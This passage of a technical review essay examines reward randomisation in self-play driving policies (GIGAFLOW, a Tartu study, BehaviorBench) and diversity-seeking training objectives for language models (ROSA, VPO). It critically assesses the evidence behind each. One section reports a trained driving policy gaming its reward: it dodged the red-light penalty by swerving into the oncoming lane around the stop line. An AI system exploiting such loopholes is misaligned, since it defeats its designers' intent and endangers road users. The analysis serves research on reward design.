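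The nuPlan result is also weak evidence of skill in traffic. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) point out that a simple planner which follows its lane and checks for collisions already scores about 92 on Val14, so negotiating with other drivers can add little to the score.

The best-known figure from GIGAFLOW is an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving, or about 3 million kilometres, between incidents (collisions or leaving the road). For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But the two figures come from very different conditions. All 50 drivers in each simulated world used the same policy with the same safety-first weights. The test removed the random noise in how vehicles move, used regular traffic lights and let drivers make 15 decisions a second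 instead of about three. Each driver also saw other vehicles as slightly larger than they were, which made it leave more room. The figure therefore measures how safely GIGAFLOW's careful drivers share a road with one another. Self-play agents usually do well with their own copies, as the cooks who all moved clockwise did.

### Separating the rewards from everything else

GIGAFLOW randomises many things besides rewards. Vehicles differ in size, acceleration and response to steering, and traffic lights have irregular timings or don't work at all. Up to 5 per cent of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent sometimes brake hard for no reason. Either these variations or the large amount of training could make a policy robust even if every driver had the same reward.

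In an ablation, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used about 30 per cent of the full computing budget to train versions of GIGAFLOW without reward conditioning, without reward randomisation, and without the noise or variation in how vehicles move. They added up how far each version fell short of a perfect score on nuPlan, Waymax and one set of CARLA routes. They show the results in a bar chart but do not discuss in the text how much the random rewards contributed.

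Even a clear difference in that chart would be hard to interpret. Without random rewards, the network no longer has to learn many conflicting goals, which could improve its driving, but it also trains in more uniform traffic, which could worsen it. The benchmark score combines the two effects. To separate them, researchers could give the tested driver a fixed reward throughout training and randomise only the rewards of the traffic around it. Testing after different amounts of training would also show whether more training can make up for less varied traffic.

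### Careless drivers in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, adapted the GIGAFLOW approach, aiming to eventually run a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on the city's map, which has 436 kilometres of lanes, and used networks about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. Their main network, a Transformer, was trained on 57 years of driving.

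Sisask and colleagues use a collision penalty of C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed and C is a weight that each driver draws between 0 and 1. Unlike in GIGAFLOW, a driver with a weight close to zero loses almost no reward in a crash at any speed. To find out whether the weights affected behaviour, they recorded events in the last tenth of the Transformer's training.

Drivers that gave little weight to collisions crashed more often. Pairs in which both drivers had collision weights below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of pairs on the road but 8 per cent of collisions. In 49 per cent of collisions, one of the vehicles had a weight below 0.1, although random pairing would put such a driver in only about 19 per cent of pairs. If one driver was careless, the other's weight made little difference, which suggests that careful drivers have a limited ability to avoid careless ones. The training rules may exaggerate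 these figures a little, because a collision ends the drive only for vehicles with a weight of at least 0.5, so a careless driver can carry on and crash again.

Drivers left the road more often when the penalty weight for doing so was below 0.25. Above that value the weight made no difference, so about three quarters of the draws produced the same behaviour. Lane position, by contrast, followed the preferred position closely over nearly the whole range.

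Random weights produced the intended variety, but it is unclear whether that variety made the policy more robust, because Sisask and colleagues did not train a version with fixed weights for comparison. On the benchmarks, they set every penalty and lane weight to the highest value used in training, and their policies did worse than GIGAFLOW's. The Transformer scored 96.4 on Waymax. On the three sets of CARLA routes, it scored between 17 and 29, while GIGAFLOW scored between 92 and 99. The Transformer collided with vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did, but it often broke traffic rules, left its route or got stuck.

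The gap is hard to attribute to any one cause. GIGAFLOW had a larger network, far more training and CARLA's own maps. Some infractions came from rules that differed between training and the test. For example, Sisask and colleagues didn't penalise drivers for ignoring stop signs, because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. In 62 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had no other vehicle to give way to.

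### The red light and the oncoming lane

Sisask and colleagues also inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations and attributed about 84 per cent of them to another mismatch between CARLA and their own simulator. CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, whereas their simulator penalises only touching the line while the light is red.

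In the other 16 per cent, the policy had found a loophole. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The car swerved into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and drove through the junction without a penalty.

Random weights could not have closed this loophole. The penalty is

C_red × (number of red stop lines crossed)

and the detour crosses none, so it costs nothing under this term whatever the value of C_red. A higher weight makes crossing the line less attractive than stopping, but it also makes crossing the line less attractive than the detour. It doesn't affect the choice between stopping and taking the detour. The reward did include a separate penalty for facing the wrong way along a lane, and the tests used its maximum weight, but this was evidently not enough to prevent the manoeuvre.

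Leaving the side of the pavement out of the delivery robot's features only made its policies less varied. If the features leave out something that matters at a traffic light, every sampled reward is wrong in the same way, and an ensemble of reward functions that all count the same events would share the error.

Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. This would change the feature so that the detour is penalised. They also note that GIGAFLOW's driver committed very few red-light violations, although they believe its lights and penalty work similarly. The loophole therefore allows the behaviour but doesn't guarantee it, and nobody has yet explained why one policy learned it and the other apparently didn't.

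### What conditioning costs

A network that can drive in many styles may drive less well in the one style the designer wants. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) call this loss the diversity tax in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. They trained five types of driver on scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, with 1.5 billion steps and four random seeds for each.

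Marvi and colleagues define the score in the table as the percentage of drives that reach the goal without a collision. In the Waymo test, copies of the policy control all 32 vehicles. On nuPlan and a third dataset, Argoverse 2, the policy controls one car among recorded traffic that doesn't react to it.

| Training method | Waymo | nuPlan | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 99.29 | 97.97 | 78.03 |
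| GIGAFLOW-style reward weights | 94.70 | 91.82 | 69.44 |
| DIAYN, with five skills | 98.36 | 97.16 | 75.00 |
| Varying amounts of entropy | 98.33 | 95.67 | 76.92 |
| Drivers that confuse their neighbours | 99.41 | 99.12 | 82.39 |

GIGAFLOW-style random reward weights lowered scores by 4.6 points on Waymo and by between 6 and 9 points on the other datasets. Marvi and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy having to represent incompatible objectives when the weights vary. The four-legged robot in *Walk These Ways* had a similar drop in performance on flat ground.

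However, this was a small imitation of GIGAFLOW. It varied three weights instead of ten numbers, used a network about an eighth of the size, and trained for roughly 1/670 as many steps. A network needs more experience to learn many styles well, so a short run is likely to exaggerate how much performance suffers from learning them.

Which weights are randomised may matter even more. Marvi and colleagues varied the reward for reaching the goal and the penalties for collisions and leaving the road. GIGAFLOW always gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and varies only how close the driver must get. Marvi and colleagues' GIGAFLOW-style driver may therefore have spent part of its training with little reward for reaching the goal, and it failed to finish 1.81 per cent of its Waymo drives, against 0.24 per cent for plain self-play. They tested all the conditioned policies in a "neutral" setting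 that they define only for their own method, so it is unclear which three weights the GIGAFLOW-style driver had in the test.

The researchers were also comparing rival methods with their own, and may have spent more effort tuning their own. Still, the GIGAFLOW-style driver came last on all three datasets, by more than the usual variation between seeds, and DIAYN and the entropy method also did worse than plain self-play. So variety probably reduces performance somewhat at small scale. GIGAFLOW's own results show that a reward-conditioned driver can be excellent after enough training, but not that it is better than a driver trained at the same scale with a fixed reward.

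### Drivers that confuse their neighbours

Marvi and colleagues propose a method that keeps the ordinary driving reward and adds variety in a different way. In each episode, half the drivers try to make the others uncertain about what to do. The network receives the driver's role as an input, and at test time every driver has the ordinary role.

To estimate a driver's uncertainty U, the method runs its network five times on the same situation, each time with a random selection of units switched off, and measures how much the answers disagree. For the choice of action, the measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the five answers, as in trajectory diversity. The method adds the spread in the five predictions of future reward. A confusing driver then earns, besides its normal reward,

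⅓ Σ over its three nearest neighbours j of [Uⱼ(t) − Uⱼ(t − 1)]

Confusing drivers are rewarded for increasing a neighbour's confusion, not for its level, so they get no extra reward for following a neighbour that is already confused. Without discounting, a rise in confusion followed by an equal fall gives a total reward of zero. As ordinary drivers learn to handle one kind of awkward situation, the confusing drivers have to find another. AlphaStar's exploiters also search for weaknesses, but they are separate agents, whereas here a single network controls both the ordinary and the confusing drivers.

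The network's uncertainty was a reasonable guide to difficulty. In the tenth of cases where its uncertainty was lowest, 1 per cent of drives ended in a collision, left the road or did not finish, compared with 15 per cent in the tenth where it was highest.

On Waymo, the improvement over plain self-play is only 0.12 points. Marvi and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but a two-sided test on their rounded averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The gain on nuPlan, from 97.97 to 99.12, is more convincing.

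The improvement is mostly in reaching the goal, which rose from 98.27 to 99.24 per cent. The collision rate hardly changed on nuPlan, from 9.61 to 9.53 per cent, and rose on Waymo from 1.92 to 2.25 per cent. These rates don't fit the definition of the score. If 9.53 per cent of drives included a collision, at most 90.47 per cent could have reached the goal without one, yet the reported score is 99.12. The two measures must count collisions differently, but Marvi and colleagues do not explain how. Their results support the claim that the new driver finishes more journeys on unfamiliar roads, but not that it is safer.

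Their ablations suggest that the variety has to be controlled. When the network wasn't given its role, the Waymo score fell to 99.18, slightly below plain self-play. It fell to 99.04 when three quarters of the drivers were in the confusing role, and to 98.84 when confusing drivers were introduced before all the drivers had learned to drive. With a quarter of the drivers in the confusing role, the score was practically the same as with half.

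*CounterPlay* (2026) looks for weaknesses by taking situations in which a self-play driver failed and having the driver retry them under different reward weights.

### Traffic that self-play never met

Distelzweig and colleagues tested how policies trained by plain self-play perform among other kinds of driver. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, includes 1,000 busy scenarios from the Waymo data, with merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic. The planner being tested controls one car, and the researchers vary what controls the others. Those cars can follow self-play policies, IDM, a model trained to imitate people, or recordings that don't react. They can also be driven by a reward-conditioned network built on the GIGAFLOW model, with reward weights set for aggressive, normal or cautious driving.

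A scenario scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and lane-keeping. The table shows averages out of 100 on the busy scenarios.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM | Recordings | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 | 58.4 | 44.3 |
| Rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
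| Combination of the two | 59.4 | 48.5 | 41.7 | 64.0 | 47.6 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that plain self-play overfits to its training partners, but the scores alone are weaker evidence for this than they appear. When IDM traffic replaces self-play traffic, the self-play planner's score falls by 22 per cent, but the score of the rule-based planner, which had no training partners, also falls, by 17 per cent. IDM traffic is evidently harder to handle in these scenarios even without overfitting.

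The self-play planner caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself, but at least ten times as many when driving with IDM. Its collision rate with IDM did not improve steadily over 100 billion training steps. A more detailed reward that also covered comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap. So neither more self-play nor a more detailed single reward taught the planner to deal with drivers it had not trained with.

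Random rewards are an obvious candidate for closing this gap, and Distelzweig and colleagues describe GIGAFLOW as a compelling solution. But they used their reward-conditioned drivers only as traffic, not as planners in this comparison, so the benchmark does not test whether random rewards would close the gap. They also object that GIGAFLOW needs an enormous amount of training, and that the designer has to choose a good distribution of weights instead of the weights themselves.

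Choosing weights for a particular driving style can also be difficult, and setting every safety weight to its maximum may not produce the safest driver. In a separate test among IDM traffic, the aggressive driver had the most collisions and reached its goal most often, as expected. But the cautious driver collided slightly more often than the normal one, apparently because hesitating in dense traffic is also dangerous.

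The combined planner in the table is an alternative that needs fewer resources. It uses the rule-based planner by default and switches to the self-play policy only when none of the rule-based options is acceptable. When it switches, it simulates the policy's top-ranked actions for one second, scores them and chooses one. It beat both of its components in four of the five kinds of traffic in the table, and came within 0.2 points of the better component in the fifth.

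### Conventions that only people can supply

Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of them, although it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one case. The cars had found a safe convention for taking turns that did not depend on the stop line, and a human driver who expects priority on the main road would not know it.

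At crossings, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39 per cent of the time. It gave way to pedestrians who were already walking in 85 per cent of cases, mostly by passing behind them instead of stopping. It also changed into the correct lane before turning in 127 of 128 cases. So the policy learned behaviour from self-play that helps a car arrive without crashing, but it learned nothing reliable about who should go first.

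Random weights don't help with right of way, because no term in the reward depends on who has priority. A designer could add one, but Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a stop line. Recordings of human driving contain this information, so nobody has to define it. Sisask and colleagues therefore suggest combining self-play with human data, and cite *Human-Like Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play and a Pinch of Human Data*, by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), as a demonstration.

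A common way to combine them is to train one policy to imitate people, and then to penalise the self-play driver for moving too far from it:

maximise J(π) − β · (divergence between π and the imitation policy)

Setting β to zero gives ordinary self-play, while a very large β gives plain imitation. *CounterPlay* describes one such method, SPICED, which uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence and only a small human dataset. *SPACeR* (2025) also warns that drivers that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. It uses a large reference model to give self-play drivers an extra reward for human-like behaviour.

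BehaviorBench gives some idea of how human-like random weights can make driving without such help. Recorded human driving scores 0.80 on its measure of realism. On the busy scenarios, plain self-play scored 0.64, the mixture of reward-conditioned drivers and IDM both scored 0.67, and the model trained to imitate people scored 0.74. The reward-conditioned drivers also had a more detailed reward than the plain self-play policy, which may account for their small advantage over it.

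When used as a planner, the model trained only by imitation scored 27.7 on the busy scenarios with IDM traffic, compared with 46.7 for plain self-play. It also left the road more often than any other planner. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the car drifting into situations that its human examples didn't cover.

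## How can one policy serve many possible rewards at once?

GIGAFLOW's network receives its reward weights as an input, so it can drive differently for each set of weights. Often, though, nobody can supply the weights. A student who asks a language model to solve an equation may want one line or a full lesson, and the question may not say which. Maximising the average reward over everything the student might want amounts to training on a single reward, as with the delivery robot, so the variety is lost. If the rewards are opposed, with half the students scoring a short answer 1 and a long one −1 and the other half doing the reverse, every answer averages zero and there is nothing left to learn.

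### Scoring a set by its best answer

GX-Chen and colleagues avoid this with a method called ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions). It draws n answers independently from the policy, draws a reward function, and keeps only the score of the best answer under that function. With Y₁ to Yₙ as the answers and ρ as the distribution of reward functions R, training maximises the average of this score:

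J(π) = E over Y₁, …, Yₙ ~ π and R ~ ρ of [ max over i of R(Yᵢ) ]

An answer can now raise the score by being the best under one reward function, even if it does badly under the others.

Suppose there are two reward functions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The first pays 1 only for answer A, and the second pays 1 only for answer B. If the policy gives A with probability p and B otherwise, a set of n answers contains no A with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and no B with probability pⁿ, so

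J = 0.7 [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] + 0.3 [1 − pⁿ]

Suppose a reward function favours either answer A, with probability 0.7, or answer B, with probability 0.3. A policy draws n independent answers, each of which is A with probability p and otherwise B, and succeeds if at least one is the favoured answer. Its chance of success is highest where 0.7(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.3pⁿ⁻¹. For n = 2, the best policy gives A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30. For n = 4, the probabilities are 0.57 and 0.43, because four draws will usually include an A even when each draw is less likely to be A.

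| Probability of A | Average score of one answer | Best of 2 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.790 | 0.922 |
| 0.57 | 0.528 | 0.773 | 0.944 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.938 |

GX-Chen and colleagues say that ROSA produces diversity without sacrificing expected reward. That is true when the reward functions are equally likely, because their right answers then have the same average reward. In this example, however, someone who asks only once gets an average score of 0.58 or 0.53 instead of 0.70.

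For any number of reward functions with one right answer each, the best policy gives the i-th answer with probability

pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1) αᵢ^(−1/(n−1)) / Σⱼ αⱼ^(−1/(n−1))

where αᵢ is the probability of the i-th reward function, and the sum covers the k most likely functions. The rest get no probability at all, and k is the largest number for which every pᵢ is positive. With reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the policy for n = 2 gives the three answers 78, 22 and 0 per cent of the time. For n = 4 the shares are 55, 31 and 14 per cent. A designer who wants to cover rare preferences therefore needs a larger n.

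### Which answer earns the credit

To train on this objective, GX-Chen and colleagues treat the set as one action whose reward is the best score in it. REINFORCE multiplies that reward by the gradient of the set's log probability. Since the answers are independent, this gradient is the sum of the gradients of each answer's log probability. Every answer is therefore credited with the best score, including the useless ones.

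The fix is to subtract a baseline. The gradient of log π(Yᵢ) averages to zero, so subtracting anything that doesn't depend on Yᵢ from its credit leaves the average update unchanged. The method subtracts the best score among the other answers. With m sampled reward functions, the estimate of the gradient is

ĝ = (1/m) Σₖ Σᵢ [ max over j of Rₖ(Yⱼ) − max over j ≠ i of Rₖ(Yⱼ) ] ∇ log π(Yᵢ)

The term in brackets is the amount by which the set's score would fall without answer i. If four answers score 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, removing the second lowers the set's score from 0.9 to 0.6, so that answer gets a credit of 0.3. The others get zero because removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged. Under another reward function, a different answer may be the best and get the credit, so training preserves several kinds of answer.

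If two answers tie for the best score, neither gets credit. This discourages repetition but also slows learning. Suppose a reward function gives right answers a score of 1, and the policy answers correctly half the time. In a set of eight, a right answer gets credit only if the other seven are all wrong, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore suggest an n of at least 2 but less than twice the number of reward functions. They also offer a softer version that replaces the maximum with a weighted average in which better answers count for more. They prove that many such scoring rules have the same best policy as the maximum when the reward functions are equally likely.

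### Bonuses and best-of-n training

The next table compares ROSA with other ways of encouraging variety. Answers A and B are right and C is wrong. The first four scores use a single reward function that gives 1 for either right answer. The entropy bonus has a weight of 1, and the diversity bonus multiplies each answer's reward by the share of other answers that differ from it. ROSA uses two equally likely reward functions, one that rewards A and one that rewards B.

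| Policy | Average reward | With entropy bonus | With diversity bonus | Best of 2 | ROSA, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Half A, half C | 0.50 | 1.19 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Half A, half B | 1 | 1.69 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 30% A, 30% B, 40% C | 0.60 | 1.69 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

Both bonuses rank a policy that is wrong half the time above one that is always right. The optimal policy under the entropy bonus always gives some wrong answers. The diversity bonus has its optimum at half A and half B, with no wrong answers, but it can lead training through bad policies first.

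If A and B are both right answers, best-of-n training on one reward gives the same score to a policy that always answers A and one that splits its answers evenly between A and B. So it does not favour variety among right answers. GX-Chen and colleagues note that a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, however many attempts count towards the score.

ROSA's only optimum is half A and half B. GX-Chen and colleagues also claim that it ranks imperfect policies correctly by their rewards, but the last row is a counterexample, because ROSA scores a policy that is wrong 40 per cent of the time higher than one that always gives A. Its advantage is narrower. Moving probability from the wrong answer to either right one always raises the score, so ROSA gives no incentive to keep a wrong answer for the sake of variety.

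ROSA also requires more information than an entropy bonus does. Someone has to specify that A and B should get separate rewards, which is easy with two known answers and harder when nobody can list the right answers.

### Opposed rules, answer lengths and six curves

The first experiment tests opposed rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small network to continue a sequence of three integers with five more. One reward is 1 if all five have the same parity as the last given integer, −1 if all five have the opposite parity, and 0 otherwise. The second reward is the first with its sign reversed. Plain policy gradient did no better than the untrained network, with or without a diversity bonus, because the two rewards average to zero for every answer.

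Under ROSA, two answers of the same type score 1 under one rule and −1 under the other, which averages zero, but a pair with one of each type scores 1 under both. The trained network satisfied a given rule about 50 per cent of the time, which is the most an even split can achieve with one answer. Integers chosen at random did so about 3 per cent of the time. Performance with several answers is usually measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right, which for an even split is 75 per cent with two samples and 94 per cent with four. The experiment confirms the theory, but it doesn't show how much ROSA helps with ordinary rewards, because the average reward was certain to fail here.

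The answer-length experiment used MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Each of four reward functions gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer within its assigned range of lengths. Plain policy gradient mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges, with about the same overall pass@k. GX-Chen and colleagues show these results in plots but don't give the pass rates as numbers.

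Their sample answers show that the variety can be superficial. Asked to evaluate (1 + 2i)6 − 3i, the model gave one correct answer in 196 characters and another in 4,245. The long answer repeats the same two steps several times, with general remarks about complex numbers in between. It satisfies a reward for length, but would teach a student little more than the short answer.

A third experiment uses six reward functions with probabilities, or weights, of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Given a horizontal position x on a graph, the policy chooses a height y, and each function gives the highest reward for a height on its own curve. With a low entropy bonus, policy gradient settled on the functions with the largest weights. With a high one, it also chose heights that suited none of the functions. ROSA covered all the curves, and GX-Chen and colleagues report that it did so in proportion to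 their weights. For the set size of eight that they used, the formula predicts slightly more even shares where the curves are far apart, with about 25, 20 and 12 per cent for weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

### Eight judges, some of them wrong

The most practical test concerns unreliable rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on MATH problems with eight judges. Each judge had a target answer and gave a reward of 1 to any response that matched it. In different runs, six, three or one of the eight judges had the correct target, and the model was not told which.

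ROSA handled the wrong judges better than plain policy gradient did. It also beat two pessimistic ways of combining the scores, one of which takes the lowest of the eight. Taking the lowest score is a weak baseline in this test, because that score is zero for every answer unless all the judges share a target. A model trained with ROSA on the unreliable judges also had a higher pass@k on AIME 2025, a set of harder competition problems not used in its training. These results are also reported only as plots.

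The gain may come from hedging, which means giving several plausible answers in the hope that one is right. Suppose three of the eight judges are correct and training reaches the best policy for a single problem. The table shows how often one answer is right and how often at least one of eight is.

| Targets of the five wrong judges | Average reward, one answer | Average reward, eight answers | ROSA (n = 2), one answer | ROSA (n = 2), eight answers |
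|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 100% | 100% | 69% | 99.99% |
| All the same | 0% | 0% | 38% | 98% |

If the wrong judges disagree with each other, the correct answer has the highest average reward, and hedging only makes a single answer less reliable. If they agree, training on the average reward teaches the policy the wrong answer, while a policy trained with ROSA still gives the correct one some of the time. A majority vote among the eight answers would usually choose the wrong one, since the policy gives it 62 per cent of the time, and so would a vote among the judges. Hedging therefore helps only if an independent check, such as a proof checker or a person who can recognise a correct solution, picks out the correct answer. The pass@k measure assumes that this check is perfect.

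Hedging may not explain the whole gain. The model can't predict the wrong judges' targets on a new problem unless those targets follow some pattern. If they don't, mainly mathematical skill carries over to new problems, and ROSA may lose less of that skill to the noise. Accuracy with a single answer (pass@1) would help separate the two explanations, because better learning should help even at the first attempt, while hedging should help mainly as the number of attempts grows.

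### Writing several answers in one response

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, use nearly the same objective for tasks whose reward has several parts, such as a separate score for each test that a program must pass. Their method, VPO, draws weights w that add up to one, with every such set equally likely, and scores a set S of answers by

R(S) = E over w of [ max over y in S of w·r(y) ]

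where r(y) is the list of scores for answer y. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this is a special case of their objective, with w·r as the random reward function.

The methods differ in how they produce the set. ROSA draws its answers independently, so they often repeat. In the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the best policy for n = 2 gives the same answer twice 58 per cent of the time and scores 0.79 on average. VPO trains a model to write three answers one after another in a single response, so each can depend on the earlier ones. In the same example, a model that wrote A and then B would score 1 every time. However, all the answers in a response share the same credit, and the model must reliably follow the format. GX-Chen and colleagues say researchers still disagree about whether writing answers in sequence helps current models.

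Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared VPO with methods based on GRPO, a policy gradient algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The tasks were answering questions using facts from several paragraphs (MuSiQue), navigating mazes with conflicting prizes, solving chains of five clues (EUREQA) and calling software tools (ToolRL). The table shows the average score of the best of 30 answers under each task's usual fixed weights.

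| Training | MuSiQue | Maze | EUREQA | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.423 | 0.714 | 0.153 | 0.123 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
| GRPO, random weights | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.237 | 0.907 |
| Three answers per response, fixed weights | 0.633 | 0.436 | 0.267 | 0.905 |
| Best-of-k training, fixed weights | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| VPO | 0.832 | 0.593 | 0.279 | 0.952 |

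Random weights alone brought no benefit, as expected for a policy that gives one answer at a time and isn't told the weights. Best-of-k training accounts for most of VPO's lead over GRPO on MuSiQue and in the mazes, and slightly beats VPO on ToolRL. On EUREQA, most of the lead comes from writing three answers per response. It is unclear how much random weights add to best-of-k training and multiple answers. The fixed-weight method with three answers per response seems to reward all three instead of only the best, so no method in the comparison differs from VPO only in its weights.

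With 30 attempts at the mazes, the untrained model did better than every trained one. With three attempts, it scored 0.341 and VPO scored 0.512. So VPO helped when attempts were few, but it lost some useful variety that the untrained model had. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues measured diversity as the average distance between answers' scores. By that measure, VPO was slightly more diverse than the untrained model, so a wider spread of scores did not guarantee a better best answer.

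VPO also scores three answers in training for every one that GRPO produces. In a separate MuSiQue test, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues gave GRPO three times as many responses, and its best-of-3 score rose from 0.741 to 0.763, compared with 0.779 for VPO. The extra responses closed more than half of the best-of-3 gap.

In the mazes, a reward-conditioned policy ignored the weights and scored 0.205 whether they were fixed or random. Ordinary GRPO scored more than twice as high, so the training itself may have failed, and the result is weak evidence about conditioning in general.

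For programming, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model and tested it on 279 held-out problems from LiveCodeBench. GRPO solved more problems on the first attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. They then ran an evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies promising programs, on 32 problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts. The search kept finding new solutions over 200 rounds with VPO but soon stalled with GRPO. Programming suits this approach because tests can pick out a working answer.

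VPO helps little when the parts of the reward nearly always agree. On a set of chat prompts with five such scores, it matched or underperformed ordinary training. Because it weights the parts linearly, it also misses compromises on non-convex parts of the Pareto front. ROSA could use non-linear rewards to reach these, but GX-Chen and colleagues have not tested this.

### When the task takes many steps

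The theory behind ROSA covers only single-step decisions. A language model's whole answer counts as one action, so it is easy to draw four answers to the same question and keep the best, but a delivery robot can't do the same with four crossings of a junction. The formulas for the best policy also assume that each reward function has one right answer, which no other reward function shares, whereas real preferences overlap. The algorithm can run without these assumptions, but nobody has shown what mixture of behaviours it should then produce.

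Koyamada and colleagues proposed an earlier objective, ReMax, in 2022 that deals with longer tasks. It also maximises the expected best of several tries, and it is identical to ROSA's main version when there is only one step. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) extends ReMax by placing a distribution over whole environments, covering both how they respond to actions and what they reward. In practice, the method estimates the best of several tries from uncertain predictions of each action's return, so the agent doesn't have to go back and repeat a step.

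ReMax uses variety to explore. The paper reports that it can slow a policy's convergence on one action even when the predicted returns are nearly certain. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) studies this effect for actions that are numbers, such as a steering angle. Suppose the reward is −a², so that the best action is 0, and the policy draws a from a bell curve with spread σ. If the curve is centred on 0, random variation lowers the average reward by σ² with one try, but only by about 0.36σ² with the better of two. If the curve is centred far from 0, some variation improves the better of two tries, because one of them is likely to land closer to 0. The objective therefore favours exploration until the policy gets near the best action. With a single known reward, however, the optimum is still one action. GX-Chen and colleagues want the finished policy to be varied,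 so they keep the uncertainty about the reward in the objective.

### Models that improve on random rewards

Experiments with language models need one more control, because a rise in test scores doesn't prove that a model learned from the information in its reward. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can become much more accurate even when the training rewards are random or wrong.

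Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to data contamination, meaning that the model has already seen the test problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes another mechanism, in which random rewards mainly change a policy's entropy because the algorithm clips large updates. ROSA and VPO also change how varied the answers are, so a gain in pass@k might come from the change in entropy alone.

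*Reasoning or Memorization?* uses three controls that would help to test whether a method's gains depend on what its rewards measure. One gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, another rewards only wrong answers, and the third rewards only answers that match the model's most common wrong answer. GX-Chen and colleagues tested panels with six, three and one correct judges, but not a panel with none. If ROSA still beat policy gradient when every judge was wrong or random, its advantage could not come from the judges' information. The same test would be useful for VPO, whose baselines in the main comparison all train on genuine rewards. The ROSA and VPO comparisons show that methods with access to the same rewards can perform differently, but not how much of the difference depends on what the rewards measure.

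## Does a spread of rewards protect against a wrong reward?

Suppose a designer gives the delivery robot weights of (3, 1) on speed and safety, when the right weights are (1, 3). A spread of rewards might limit the damage in two ways. If the designer has trained a separate policy for each of several rewards, someone can switch the robot to another policy. Or a single policy can avoid anything that would be bad under some plausible reward.

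In the earlier example, a robot that stores the hurried and cautious policies earns 32 under either reward if someone picks the right policy, and 16 if someone picks the wrong one. The balanced policy earns 28 under either reward. Storing several policies is therefore better if somebody later finds out what the reward should have been, and the balanced policy is better if nobody does. ROSA's eight-judge experiment is an example of storing alternatives, because it relied on an independent check to pick the right answer.

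### Average, worst case and a penalty for disagreement

A cautious policy needs a rule for combining several rewards into one score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three. For an action a and rewards R₁ to Rₖ, they are

average: M(a) = (1/k) Σᵢ Rᵢ(a)

worst case: W(a) = min over i of Rᵢ(a)

average with a penalty: U(a) = M(a) − λ · (1/k) Σᵢ (Rᵢ(a) − M(a))²

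The last rule subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a weight λ, so an action loses more when its scores differ more. In the table, three reward models (networks trained to score actions) rate one good action and two bad ones, and λ is 0.5.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
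| Bad action A | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Bad action B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

A policy trained on model 1 alone would choose bad action A. All three rules reject A, because models 2 and 3 don't share model 1's error. But the rules all choose bad action B, which every model overrates. The penalty would reject B only if λ were above 292, and a weight that large would also rule out almost any action on which the models differed even slightly.

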